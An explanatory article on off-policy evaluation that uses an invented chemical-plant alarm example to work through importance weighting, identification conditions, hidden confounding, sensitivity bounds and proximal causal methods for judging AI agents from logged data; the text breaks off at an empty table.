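# Off-policy evaluation: judging an AI agent from logged data before it acts

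## What does off-policy evaluation estimate, and what must the log contain?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision-making system would perform, using only records of decisions that another system or person made. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. In that field, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and an evaluation is "off-policy" when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the task as predicting a policy's performance before anyone deploys it.

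Off-policy evaluation involves two policies. The candidate policy, often called the target or evaluation policy in the literature, is the one the evaluator wants to judge before it acts. The logging policy, usually called the behaviour policy, chose the actions in the log. It may be an earlier version of the same agent, a fixed control rule or a team of human operators.

Off-policy evaluation is most appealing where a trial could do harm. According to *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, safety or ethical concerns often limit researchers in healthcare and education to logged data. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about agents built on large language models, which navigate websites and execute code. They argue that every live test of these agents costs money and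 may have irreversible side effects.

### An invented example: the plant alarm

Suppose a chemical plant uses software to respond to pressure alarms. When an alarm sounds, the software receives the instrument readings and either holds, leaving the process alone, or intervenes by cutting the feed. A few minutes later it receives new readings and chooses again. The episode then ends in success if the plant returns to normal operation, or in failure if there is an emergency shutdown.

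The present controller intervenes with probability 0.2 at each of the two decisions. A new agent would intervene with probability 0.8 at each. A real controller would vary these probabilities with the readings, but constant ones keep the arithmetic short. The chance of success is 0.95 after two interventions, 0.85 after one and 0.70 after none. The plant has a log of 1,000 episodes under the present controller, and for simplicity we assume its counts match the expected frequencies exactly.

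| Interventions | Success rate | Episodes in the log | Successes in the log | Episodes under the candidate, per 1,000 | Successes under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 640 | 608 |
| One | 0.85 | 320 | 272 | 320 | 272 |
| None | 0.70 | 640 | 448 | 40 | 28 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 758 | 1,000 | 908 |

The present controller therefore succeeds in 75.8% of episodes, and the new agent would succeed in 90.8%. The evaluator has the log but not the last column, and must estimate the 90.8% without running the new agent on the plant.

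### States, rewards and returns

A state is the condition of the environment when a decision is made. In the plant, it consists of the true pressure, the temperature and the wear on each valve. An observation is the part of the state that the decision-maker receives, here the instrument readings. An action is what the decision-maker does, and a reward is a number that scores what follows. The outcome is how the episode ended. In the plant, the reward is 0 after the first decision, and after the second it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

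A trajectory is one recorded episode, with its sequence of states or observations, actions and rewards, and its final outcome. The horizon is the number of decisions in a trajectory, which is two in the plant and may be in the hundreds elsewhere. Episodes in a real log often differ in length. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers tend to assume a fixed length to simplify the notation, and that shorter episodes can be padded with extra states in which nothing happens.

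The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards discounted where they matter less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first decision, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return of a plant episode is 1 or 0. The value of a policy is the average return it would get if someone ran it, which in the plant is its success rate.

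A policy's value reflects only what the reward measures, so off-policy evaluation does not correct a badly chosen reward. If each intervention also loses the plant an hour of production, and the reward omits that loss, a policy that intervenes at every decision still has the highest value available, 0.95, even if the plant's owners would not want it.

Most of the theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) uses this model with a finite number of states and actions, and represents a policy as a table of probabilities, one for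 each action in each state. The Markov assumption is more demanding than it may look. In the plant, an intervention at the first decision raises the chance of success at the end, so the process is Markov only if the state at the second decision includes every relevant effect of that intervention, such as a lower pressure.

The decision-maker often sees only part of the state. There may be no sensor to report a corroded valve, and a web agent never sees the shop's stock database. The standard model for this is the partially observed Markov decision process, in which a hidden state evolves as before but emits an observation at each step, and the policy must work from the observations. Liu and colleagues describe language-model agents this way, with the agent choosing each action based on the full history of observations and actions so far. In WebShop, a shopping environment they use as an illustration,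 the observation is the current web page and the task instruction, the action is text such as a search or a click on a purchase button, and the environment returns the next page and a reward. A policy is then a rule that maps histories to action probabilities, so the log must preserve the histories.

### Why the average of the log answers the wrong question

The quantity that off-policy evaluation estimates is

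J(candidate) = E[R], the expected return if the candidate ran.

The expectation runs over all the trajectories that the candidate and the environment could produce. To compute it, one would multiply each trajectory's return by its probability under the candidate and add the products. That probability depends on how likely the environment is to respond as it does and how likely the policy is to choose the actions it does. In the plant, the sum for the candidate is 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.908. For the logging policy, it is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.85 + 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.758. Only the frequencies differ between the two sums, because the plant responds to an intervention in the same way whichever policy orders it.

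The average of the returns in the log converges on the logging policy's value, because each logged trajectory is a draw from the distribution that policy produced. With 1,000 episodes, the average has a standard error of about 0.014, so other logs of the same size would mostly give averages between 0.73 and 0.78. A million episodes would narrow that range around the logging policy's value of 0.758, but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.908, the value of the policy being evaluated. Precup and colleagues describe this problem as a mismatch of distributions, in which the evaluator wants data from one policy but has data from another. The plain average is the right estimate only when the two policies are the same.

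Another shortcut is replay, in which the evaluator feeds the recorded readings to the candidate and notes what it would have done. Replay can follow the candidate only until it chooses a different action from the one logged. Suppose the controller held twice in an episode. The candidate will probably intervene at the first decision, and the log cannot show what would happen next, because the next readings came from a plant that nobody had touched. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for AI agents on benchmark tasks, recorded trajectories can reveal where a reviewer might have stepped in but cannot by themselves establish what stepping in would have changed.

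Replay still gives the wrong value if the evaluator keeps only the episodes in which the candidate's choices match the log at both decisions. In the plant, the two policies' choices match with probability 0.32 at each decision (0.2 × 0.8 for intervening plus 0.8 × 0.2 for holding), so about 102 of the 1,000 episodes remain. A quarter of these have two interventions, half have one and a quarter have none. Their success rate is about 0.84, which is neither policy's value. The remaining episodes still reflect how often the old controller intervened, and the evaluator has to correct for that explicitly.

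The correction is older than reinforcement learning. Survey statisticians often sample some units more heavily than others, for example one in two large firms but only one in twenty small ones. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit Horvitz and Thompson (1952) with the now standard remedy of weighting each unit by the inverse of its probability of entering the sample. Each small firm in the sample then counts as twenty. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, as long as the statistician knows these probabilities and none of them is zero.

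Precup and colleagues applied similar ideas to sequences of decisions. An agent can follow only one policy at a time, but they wanted it to learn about many from a single stream of experience, so they reweighted each episode by how much more or less likely its actions were under the candidate policy than under the logging policy. The logging policy must give every action a non-zero probability in every state, a condition that parallels the survey statistician's. Voloshin and colleagues trace the earliest off-policy evaluation methods to this work. They also point to a closely related field in causal inference, the study of dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for adjusting a patient's treatment as the illness develops. *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2025) surveys the methods that statisticians and computer scientists have developed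 since.

### Trials, simulators and benchmarks

A live trial measures J(candidate) directly. The engineers let the new agent handle real alarms and count the successes, and the only error is sampling error from the finite number of episodes. But a bad candidate can cause extra shutdowns during the trial. An agent that never intervened would fail in 300 of 1,000 episodes, against 242 for the present controller, so a trial of that length would cause about 58 extra shutdowns. Off-policy evaluation uses episodes that have already happened, so judging another candidate causes no more shutdowns.

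In a hand-built simulator, the candidate can act freely without doing damage. Engineers write equations for how pressure responds to a cut in the feed, and the candidate runs against those equations. Its score applies to the real plant only as far as the equations are accurate. Off-policy evaluation starts instead from the recorded consequences of real actions. The two approaches overlap, since some off-policy methods learn a simulator from the log, as Liu and colleagues do.

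Fixed benchmarks are the usual way to test AI agents. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for agents that call software tools, defines a benchmark as a set of tasks, a harness that runs and scores the agent, and a criterion of success. The candidate agent acts during the test, so the evaluator needs no log and no correction. But the benchmark's designers choose the tasks, whereas a plant's log comes from the alarms that the plant really has. The log, however, holds evidence only about actions that the logging policy sometimes took. The audit also identifies an assumption behind every benchmark score, that the verdict on a task matches what an expert would conclude from the full record. The same assumption applies to the success column of a log.

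### What a usable log holds

If an evaluator wants to estimate the value of an agent that did not exist when the log was made, the log should contain the following for each decision and each episode.

| Field | In the plant | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What the decision-maker saw | The readings on arrival, and those before them | The candidate's action probabilities depend on them |
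| Actions available | Hold or intervene; hold only, if maintenance has locked the feed valve | A forced action is not a choice |
| Action taken | Intervene | It ties the consequences to a cause |
| Propensity | 0.2 | It shows how over- or under-represented the action is |
| Reward | 0 after the first decision | The return is the sum of the rewards |
| Outcome | Normal operation or shutdown | It allows a check on the reward, or a new reward later |
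| End of the episode | Ended after the second decision | It separates a finished episode from a broken record |
| System version | Controller release and settings | It identifies the logging policy |

The log must record, at the moment of decision, what the decision-maker saw. An evaluator who reconstructs this later from a database may mistakenly include information the decision-maker didn't have, such as a reading that arrived ten minutes late. Sawarni and colleagues study whether a reviewer should check an agent's tool calls. In their experiments, the software records the agent's proposed action and the history so far, and only then decides at random whether to send the proposal for review. Because a review may change what the agent does next, the log should also record the proposed and executed actions separately.

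Propensity, the probability with which the logging policy chose the logged action, is the field that ordinary event logs are most likely to lack. A controller that chooses by comparing a random number with a threshold of 0.2 can easily log the 0.2, but a human operator cannot record the probability behind their own choice. Precup and colleagues acknowledge that the action probabilities may be unknown for complex agents, and one of their methods does not need them. An evaluator can also estimate missing propensities from the log, but Voloshin and colleagues found that when those estimates are poor, methods that rely on them do worse than simple methods that predict returns directly.

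Different system versions can choose the same action with different probabilities, so the version affects the numbers. Liu and colleagues treat the logging policy as unknown because logs may mix different language models, prompting strategies and agent versions. Suppose that half of the plant's 1,000 episodes came from an older controller that intervened with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. The log would then contain about 145 episodes with two interventions. Pooling all the episodes would give an average intervention rate of 0.35, and a single controller with that rate would produce only about 123 such episodes. If each episode has a version number, the evaluator can give every action its true propensity, 0.2 or 0.5 for an intervention, and use both halves of the log.

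## What must be true of the log for the estimate to mean anything?

A log can contain every field in the table above and still lead to a wrong estimate, because off-policy evaluation also depends on conditions about how the data were generated. Several of these conditions concern facts that nobody recorded. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. If the candidate's value is not identifiable, a longer log makes a wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

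### Three conditions that link the log to the candidate

The conditions are easiest to state with potential outcomes. Y(a) is the outcome an episode would have if the decision-maker took action a. Every alarm has a Y(intervene) and a Y(hold), but only one of them happens. When an episode has several decisions, Rₜ(a₁,…,aₜ) and Sₜ₊₁(a₁,…,aₜ) are the reward and next state that would follow actions a₁,…,aₜ. Aₜ is the action logged at decision t, and Hₜ is the recorded history up to that decision.

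Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, give a compact version of the three standard conditions:

- Consistency: Rₜ = Rₜ(A₁,…,Aₜ), and likewise for the states.
- Sequential ignorability: at every decision t, the later potential rewards and states are independent of Aₜ, given Hₜ.
- Overlap: given any history Hₜ, the logging policy takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability. For judging a single candidate, it is enough that the logging policy sometimes takes each action the candidate would take.

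For one decision in a recorded situation x, they combine as follows:

E[Y(a) | x] = E[Y(a) | x, A = a] = E[Y | x, A = a]

The first equality uses ignorability and the second uses consistency. Overlap ensures that the log contains cases with situation x and action a, so the last term is defined. The evaluator then averages over the situations and the candidate's choices.

Consistency means that an action in the log is the same action the candidate would take, with the same effect. It fails if the operators' "intervene" sometimes meant closing the feed valve halfway, while the candidate always closes it fully. It also fails if the log records the command but the valve sometimes sticks. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, study logs that contain only noisy proxies for the true actions. They use the next state as evidence of what was done, much as a drop in flow would show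 that the valve had moved. When a language model acts by writing, the action is the text, and *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) states consistency for the text itself. A log that keeps only a label such as "advised a restart" may therefore merge messages that had different effects.

Overlap fails wherever a fixed rule made the choice. If an interlock always cuts the feed above a certain pressure, no episode shows what holding would do there, and a candidate that sometimes holds at that pressure has a value the log cannot determine. (Actions that are possible but rare cause a different problem, loss of precision, which the next section covers.)

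Sequential ignorability rules out hidden confounders. Among episodes with the same recorded history, the logging policy's choice of action must carry no further information about how the episode would go under either action. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) call this assumption "often overlooked and unstated". They argue that the assumption almost always fails when the logging policy is unknown, and that even automated systems in technology firms use features that their logs omit.

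*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) gives an example from driving. Suppose engineers judge a self-driving policy from footage of human drivers at intersections. Tired drivers have more accidents and also drive more slowly, but the camera does not record tiredness. A naive evaluation would then favour a policy that drives fast. If the logging system instead chooses each action by a random draw that depends only on what it records, unrecorded factors cannot directly affect the choice.

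### Conditions on the record, the environment and the reward

The propensity in the log must equal the rate at which the logging policy chose the action in that recorded situation. Suppose a safety layer turns some of the controller's holds into interventions after the controller has logged its probability. The log then gives 0.2 for an intervention when the real rate is 0.3. Evaluators can easily detect this error because interventions occur more often than the logged propensities predict. They can also check the average importance weight, which should be 1. For a candidate that intervenes with probability 0.8, the weight of an intervention is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and that of a hold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. At a real intervention rate of 0.3, these average about 1.38. Evaluators can avoid the problem when the randomisation is deliberate. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*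 (2026) cites work on a search engine whose engineers added controlled randomness to the scores that placed its advertisements, so the propensities were known by construction.

Many methods also need the recorded state to be Markov, meaning that the next state and reward have the same distribution given (Sₜ, Aₜ) as given (Hₜ, Aₜ). A relief valve that weakens each time it opens breaks this condition if the log records only the current pressure. Bruns-Smith (2022) points out in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that when a hidden state persists, many estimators are biased even on data from a randomised trial. Methods that reweight whole trajectories are an exception, since they do not rely on the current state alone.

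After deployment, the environment must respond to actions as it did in the log, and the mix of situations must stay the same. A new feedstock can suddenly change either. Sometimes the policy itself causes the change, because people adapt to it. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) deals with people who alter their own features in response to a decision rule. It uses their behaviour under the logging policy to model how burdensome such changes are for them, and builds its estimators on that model.

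Episodes must not influence one another. Suppose two units of the plant share a relief line, so that cutting the feed to one raises the pressure in the other. The present controller intervenes at 20% of decisions in the neighbouring unit. If the new agent ran both units, it would intervene there at 80% of decisions, so the log would mostly describe episodes with fewer interventions next door than the agent would make. Language-model agents have a similar problem when one task leaves changed files behind for the next. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) lists independent tasks among the conditions for evaluating an agent's decisions from logged runs, and valid resets of the environment among the conditions for restarting a run from a recorded state.

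Finally, the reward must measure what the plant's owners want. It can leave out a cost, as in the example of lost production, or stop measuring too early. An episode may count as a success even though the response damaged a seal that fails a month later. An average can also hide who is harmed, so Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, recommend separate evaluations for subgroups that may need protection.

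An evaluator can check some of these conditions against the log, but only in part.

| Condition | What the log can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Commands with no matching change in the readings | Whether the candidate would carry out the action in the same way |
| No hidden confounders | Nothing directly | Whether an unrecorded fact drove both choice and outcome |
| Overlap | Recorded situations where an action is rare or absent | Situations that only the candidate would bring about |
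| Correct propensities | A mismatch between recorded probabilities and frequencies | Reliance on hidden facts that leaves the frequencies intact |
| Sufficient state | Earlier history that still improves predictions | Hidden conditions that have left no trace so far |
| Stable environment | Drift between early and late episodes | Changes after the log ends |
| No influence between episodes | Outcomes that vary with actions in neighbouring episodes | Effects that appear only when the candidate acts everywhere |
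| Right reward | Conflicts between the reward and the recorded outcome | Harm that nobody recorded |

### A hidden cause that reverses the ranking

The second row of the table causes the most trouble. Suppose human operators run a simpler version of the plant and make one decision per alarm. Half of the alarms are severe. The operators can tell which ones from the sound of the valve, but they do not record the severity. They intervene in 80% of severe alarms and 20% of mild ones. In severe alarms, the chance of success is 0.6 with an intervention and 0.4 without. In mild ones, it is 0.95 with and 0.9 without. As before, suppose 1,000 alarms match these frequencies exactly.

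| Alarms | Interventions | Successes | Holds | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 400 | 360 |
| All, as logged | 500 | 335 | 500 | 400 |

Intervening is better in both kinds of alarm. A policy that always intervened would have a success rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, and one that always held would have a success rate of 0.65. But the evaluator has only the bottom row, where the success rate is 0.67 for intervening and 0.80 for holding. This makes never intervening look better, because the operators mostly intervened when the outlook was already bad.

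The usual checks do not catch this. Half of the logged actions are interventions, so a recorded propensity of 0.5 matches the frequencies perfectly. Bruns-Smith proves the general point for hidden causes that arise afresh at each decision: the log gives an unbiased estimate of how often the logging policy takes an action in a recorded state, but a biased one of what follows. The missing correction is a weight for each logged case,

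w = (propensity given the recorded situation) / (propensity given the recorded situation and the hidden cause).

For interventions, w is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in severe alarms and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in mild ones. Reweighting the successes gives (240 × 0.625 + 95 × 2.5)/500 = 0.775, which is correct, but computing these weights requires knowing which alarms were severe.

Suppose instead that the operators did log the severity, but the new agent will not see it. Kim and colleagues show why the evaluator should still keep the severity column. The new agent's action probabilities, in the numerator of the importance weight, should depend only on what that agent will see. The propensities in the denominator must depend on everything in the log that influenced both choice and outcome. The estimate for always intervening is 0.775 with severity in the denominator, and it falls back to 0.67 if the column is deleted.

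An unrecorded cause also makes it harder to apply an estimate to another plant. If 80% of alarms there were severe, always intervening would succeed in 67% of cases instead of 77.5%, and the log would contain no sign of the difference. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses the combination of a hidden cause and a new setting.

### How strong must the hidden cause be?

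Without the severity column, the evaluator can still ask how much a hidden cause could change the result. Sensitivity analysis answers this by setting a limit on the cause's influence and computing every value that remains possible. The version that Kallus and Zhou use, which goes back to the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, limits the odds of an action, meaning its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. For some factor Γ (gamma, in capital form) of at least 1,

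1/Γ ≤ (odds given the recorded situation and the hidden cause) / (odds given the recorded situation) ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the alarm example, the recorded odds of intervening are 0.5/0.5 = 1, but the true odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in severe alarms and 1/4 in mild ones. The true and recorded odds differ by a factor of 4 in both cases, so the right value of Γ is 4.

Limiting the odds also limits the weight w. At a recorded propensity of 0.5 and a factor of 4, w must lie between 0.625 and 2.5. Bruns-Smith adds the constraint that, by the definition of w, the weights must average 1 across the logged cases of an action. The evaluator can then find the highest and lowest possible success rates by hand. The 500 interventions include 335 successes and 165 failures. The success rate is lowest when every success has the minimum weight, 0.625, and every failure has a weight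 of about 1.76, which brings the average to 1. That rate is 0.67 × 0.625, or about 0.42. The success rate is highest, at about 0.79, when the failures have the minimum weight instead.

| Factor Γ | Always intervene | Always hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.800 |
| 1.65 | 0.563 to 0.735 | 0.735 to 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.505 to 0.753 | 0.700 to 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.419 to 0.794 | 0.500 to 0.875 |
| No limit | 0.335 to 0.835 | 0.400 to 0.900 |

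At a factor of 4 the ranges overlap widely, so the log is not enough to rank the two policies. An evaluator who ignores the averaging constraint and only rescales the weights at the end gets ranges of 0.34 to 0.89 for intervening and 0.50 to 0.94 for holding, which are valid but wider than necessary. The bounds in the table are sharp, meaning that every value between them is possible under the assumptions.

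The last row corresponds to a bound named after the economist Charles Manski, which *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes as the standard no-assumptions bound. The operators intervened in half of the alarms, with a success rate of 0.67. For the other half, the success rate of intervening could be anything from 0 to 1. With two actions and a success rate as the outcome, such ranges always overlap, so no log is enough to rank the actions without a further assumption. The paper contributes a neural network that takes a log, an action and a factor and returns the bounds without a new optimisation for each log.

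The most useful figure to report is often the factor at which a conclusion fails, which Namkoong and colleagues call the design sensitivity. In the alarm example it is 1.65. A hidden cause that led operators to intervene in 38% of one kind of alarm and 62% of another could be enough to make the two policies equal. Operators react far more strongly than that to what they hear, so the apparent advantage of holding deserves little trust.

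The factor has to come from outside the log, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the resulting range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. That advice is sound only if the assumed factor is large enough. With a factor of 1.5, the range for intervening ends at 0.725 and the range for holding starts at 0.75, so the evaluator would confidently choose the worse policy.

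Factors from different papers are also not interchangeable. Namkoong and colleagues build on a model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, which compares the odds under one value of the hidden cause with the odds under another, rather than with the recorded odds. In that model, the alarm example has a factor of 4/(1/4) = 16. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes the two models as closely related but different.

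With real logs, an evaluator must also estimate the propensities and outcome rates used to compute the bounds. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that the result can be severely biased when the propensity estimates converge slowly, and corrects for this with estimating equations that are insensitive to small errors in those estimates. It also extends earlier sharp bounds so that they hold simultaneously for almost every situation and action, which an evaluator needs when the candidate behaves differently in different situations.

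### Bounds over many decisions

Hidden confounding can grow much worse when the same cause influences a whole sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the actions do nothing at all. A hidden coin decides at the start whether the episode will succeed. If it will, the logging policy takes action 1 with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) at each step. If it will not, that probability is 1/(1 + √Γ). With Γ = 4 on their scale, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Every policy has a value of 0.5. An evaluator with unlimited data, who reweights by the propensities given the recorded history, would instead obtain these figures:

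| Decisions | Estimate for always taking action 1 | Estimate for never taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Among episodes with action 1 at all T decisions, successful ones outnumber failed ones by Γ^(T/2) to 1, so the bias in the odds grows exponentially with T. As T grows, bounds that allow for a cause of this bias at every step soon include almost every possible value.

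One response is to assume that hidden information affected only a single, known decision. Namkoong and colleagues think this is realistic where an expert makes an opening choice and staff then follow a protocol. They tested the approach on a simulator of sepsis treatment, comparing policies that did or did not give antibiotics at the start. The true factor, Γ, was 5. Using their bounds, they could still conclude that antibiotics were better with Γ set as high as 5.6, which is above the true value. With a cruder bound, which multiplies or divides every return by Γ, they could no longer tell which policy was better at 1.75. Their experiments covered horizons of about 5 to 10 decisions, beyond which weak overlap made estimation difficult.

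Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every decision and still obtain sharp bounds on the long-run average reward. They tested the method on a random walk between two states, with a hidden influence on each move. When they assumed confounding of up to a factor of 3, the strength they had built into the test, the bounds contained the true value. The method relies on an assumption they call memoryless confounding, which means that past actions do not influence the hidden cause. Without it, they write, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". The exact bounds are also hard to compute, so they calculate them directly only for small state spaces and approximate them otherwise.

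Bruns-Smith attributes the difference between the pessimistic and optimistic results to how long the hidden cause lasts. If it arises anew at each step, like a burst of sensor noise, the recorded states still form a Markov process, and the evaluator can compute worst cases one step at a time, working backwards from the end. If it persists, like a corroded valve, earlier events carry information about it and this step-by-step method fails. Kallus and Zhou say that their assumption also covers a fixed trait of each individual, but Bruns-Smith treats a constant hidden trait as the simplest example of the hard, persistent case. Bruns-Smith adds that hidden causes in medicine nearly always persist.

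Hidden causes widen the range over several steps even when each step has a new one. Suppose three alarms follow one another, each with its own hidden severity, and an episode succeeds only if the plant clears all three. At a factor of 4, the range for always intervening is 0.42³ to 0.79³, or about 0.07 to 0.50. The true value is 0.47, and the uncorrected estimate from the log is 0.30. The upper bound is nearly seven times the lower one, compared with less than twice for a single alarm. How fast the uncertainty grows depends on the system. For a simple linear model, *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) finds that the worst-case bias grows at most linearly with the horizon if disturbances die out, but may grow exponentially if they amplify. The strength of confounding matters less in that model, because its effect grows only with the logarithm of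 the factor.

In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) drop the factor and limit how long a hidden cause can act instead of how strongly. The cause may influence one action and the state that follows, but it can affect anything later only through the recorded state. For each state and action, they collect all the transition probabilities compatible with the log, then work backwards to find the lowest and highest value of the policy. They prove that these bounds are sharp for any fixed number of decisions. For the three alarms, the bounds are 0.335³ and 0.835³, or about 0.04 and 0.58. An evaluator who cannot defend a particular factor may prefer this wider range. But the method excludes lasting hidden causes such as chronic frailty, and its bounds don't account for sampling error because the paper treats the distribution of the data as known.

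### Proxies for what the log omits

Other recorded data often contain evidence of a hidden cause. The operators did not log severity, but the plant may have stored vibration and noise readings at each alarm. Suppose vibration is high in 80% of severe alarms and 20% of mild ones, and noise is high in 90% of severe alarms and 20% of mild ones. Treating these readings as ordinary parts of the recorded situation does not solve the problem, because they are imperfect indicators of severity. Comparing alarms with the same vibration level gives estimates of 0.70 for intervening and 0.76 for holding, which is still the wrong order. Using both readings gives 0.73 and 0.72, which is the right order, but the true values are 0.775 and 0.65.

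Proximal causal inference uses the readings differently. It looks for a function of one proxy, called an outcome bridge, that stands in for the missing severity. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) defines the bridge by requiring that, among cases with the same action, its average match the average outcome at every level of the other proxy. In the alarm example, the bridge for intervening has two unknown numbers, h₁ for high vibration and h₀ for low. The log supplies two equations:

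- Among the 380 interventions with high noise, vibration was high in 292 and low in 88, and 235 succeeded. So 292h₁ + 88h₀ = 235.
- Among the 120 with low noise, vibration was high in 48 and low in 72, and 100 succeeded. So 48h₁ + 72h₀ = 100.

The solution is h₁ ≈ 0.483 and h₀ ≈ 1.067. Because h₀ exceeds 1, it is not a success rate, but the estimate uses only the average of the bridge. Vibration is high in half of all 1,000 alarms, so that average is (0.483 + 1.067)/2 = 0.775. The same steps for holding give 0.65, so the evaluator has recovered both true values without seeing the severity.

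This requires strong assumptions, which *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) states formally. Given the severity and the recorded situation, the vibration reading must be independent of the operators' choice, and the noise reading must be independent of the outcome and the vibration reading. An operator who glanced at the vibration gauge before acting would violate the first condition. The proxies must also be informative enough to reflect every difference in the hidden cause. If both readings were high in 55% of severe alarms and 45% of mild ones, the share of interventions with high vibration would differ between the two noise levels by only 0.006, against 0.37 in the example. The solution divides by that difference, so small sampling errors would become large ones. The log cannot confirm the independence conditions because they refer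 to the severity, which it does not record.

Tennenholtz and colleagues showed that successive observations in sequential data can serve as proxies. When a hidden state carries over from one step to the next, the previous and current observations are both noisy views of it. For each action, their method estimates a matrix of the probabilities of each current observation given each previous one. It inverts these matrices to undo the effect of the hidden state and chains the results along the trajectory. The method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, invertible matrices, and an extra observation from before the first decision. It also needs the hidden state to persist between steps, the same persistence that makes sensitivity bounds so wide. If the hidden state is independent from one step to the next, the method fails because the previous observation carries no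 information about the current state.

Its practical weakness is that estimating the inverse matrices from data can produce large errors or require very large samples, as Tennenholtz and colleagues warn. They propose a variant that separates the observed part of the state from the hidden part, so that the matrices need only be as large as the number of hidden states. Kallus and Zhou object, more basically, that the invertibility assumption in effect requires a proxy for every hidden confounder. A team that knows of the valve's condition can look for signs of it in the vibration data, but it has no reason to look for signs of a confounder it has not thought of.

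Recent work has mostly widened the range of problems these methods can handle and improved the estimation. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) extends bridge functions to sequences of decisions with continuous actions, such as how far to open a valve, and requires one proxy related to the reward and another related to the action. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2026) estimates separate bridge functions for the rewards and the next observations, and rotates the data through several splits so that every episode contributes to both stages of the estimation.

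When the assumptions needed to get a single number from proxies are too strong, the proxies may still give a range. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) derives bounds for a single decision from one imperfect proxy, without further restrictions on how the measurement errors arise. The bounds depend on whether the analyst assigns the proxy to the outcome side, like the vibration reading, or to the action side, like the noise reading. The analyst has to base that choice on knowledge of the plant.

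## How does reweighting logged trajectories work, and why does it fail on long tasks?

If the conditions of the previous section hold for the two-decision plant, the evaluator can recover the candidate's value by weighting each logged trajectory, a method called importance sampling.

### Why the plant's own behaviour cancels

Write μ(a | s) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in state s, and π(a | s) for the candidate's probability. The environment supplies a first state, the policy chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and so on. The probability of a two-decision trajectory τ under the logging policy is therefore a product:

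P_μ(τ) = p(s₁) × μ(a₁ | s₁) × p(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) × μ(a₂ | s₂) × p(r₂ | s₂, a₂)

Under the candidate, π replaces μ and the factors marked p, which describe the plant, stay the same. If we divide one probability by the other, those factors cancel:

w(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ) = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)]

This ratio is the importance weight. The evaluator can compute it from the logged propensities and the candidate's own probabilities, with no model of the plant. The candidate's value then becomes an average over the logging policy's trajectories:

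J(candidate) = Σ P_π(τ) R(τ) = Σ P_μ(τ) w(τ) R(τ) = E[wR] under the logging policy

The last step requires overlap but not the Markov assumption. The cancellation also works if s₂ stands for the whole recorded history, so importance sampling applies directly when the agent sees only part of the state, as Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

In the plant, as before, each intervention contributes a factor of 4 and each hold a factor of 0.25.

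| Interventions | Weight | Episodes in the log | Total weight | Successes in the log | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
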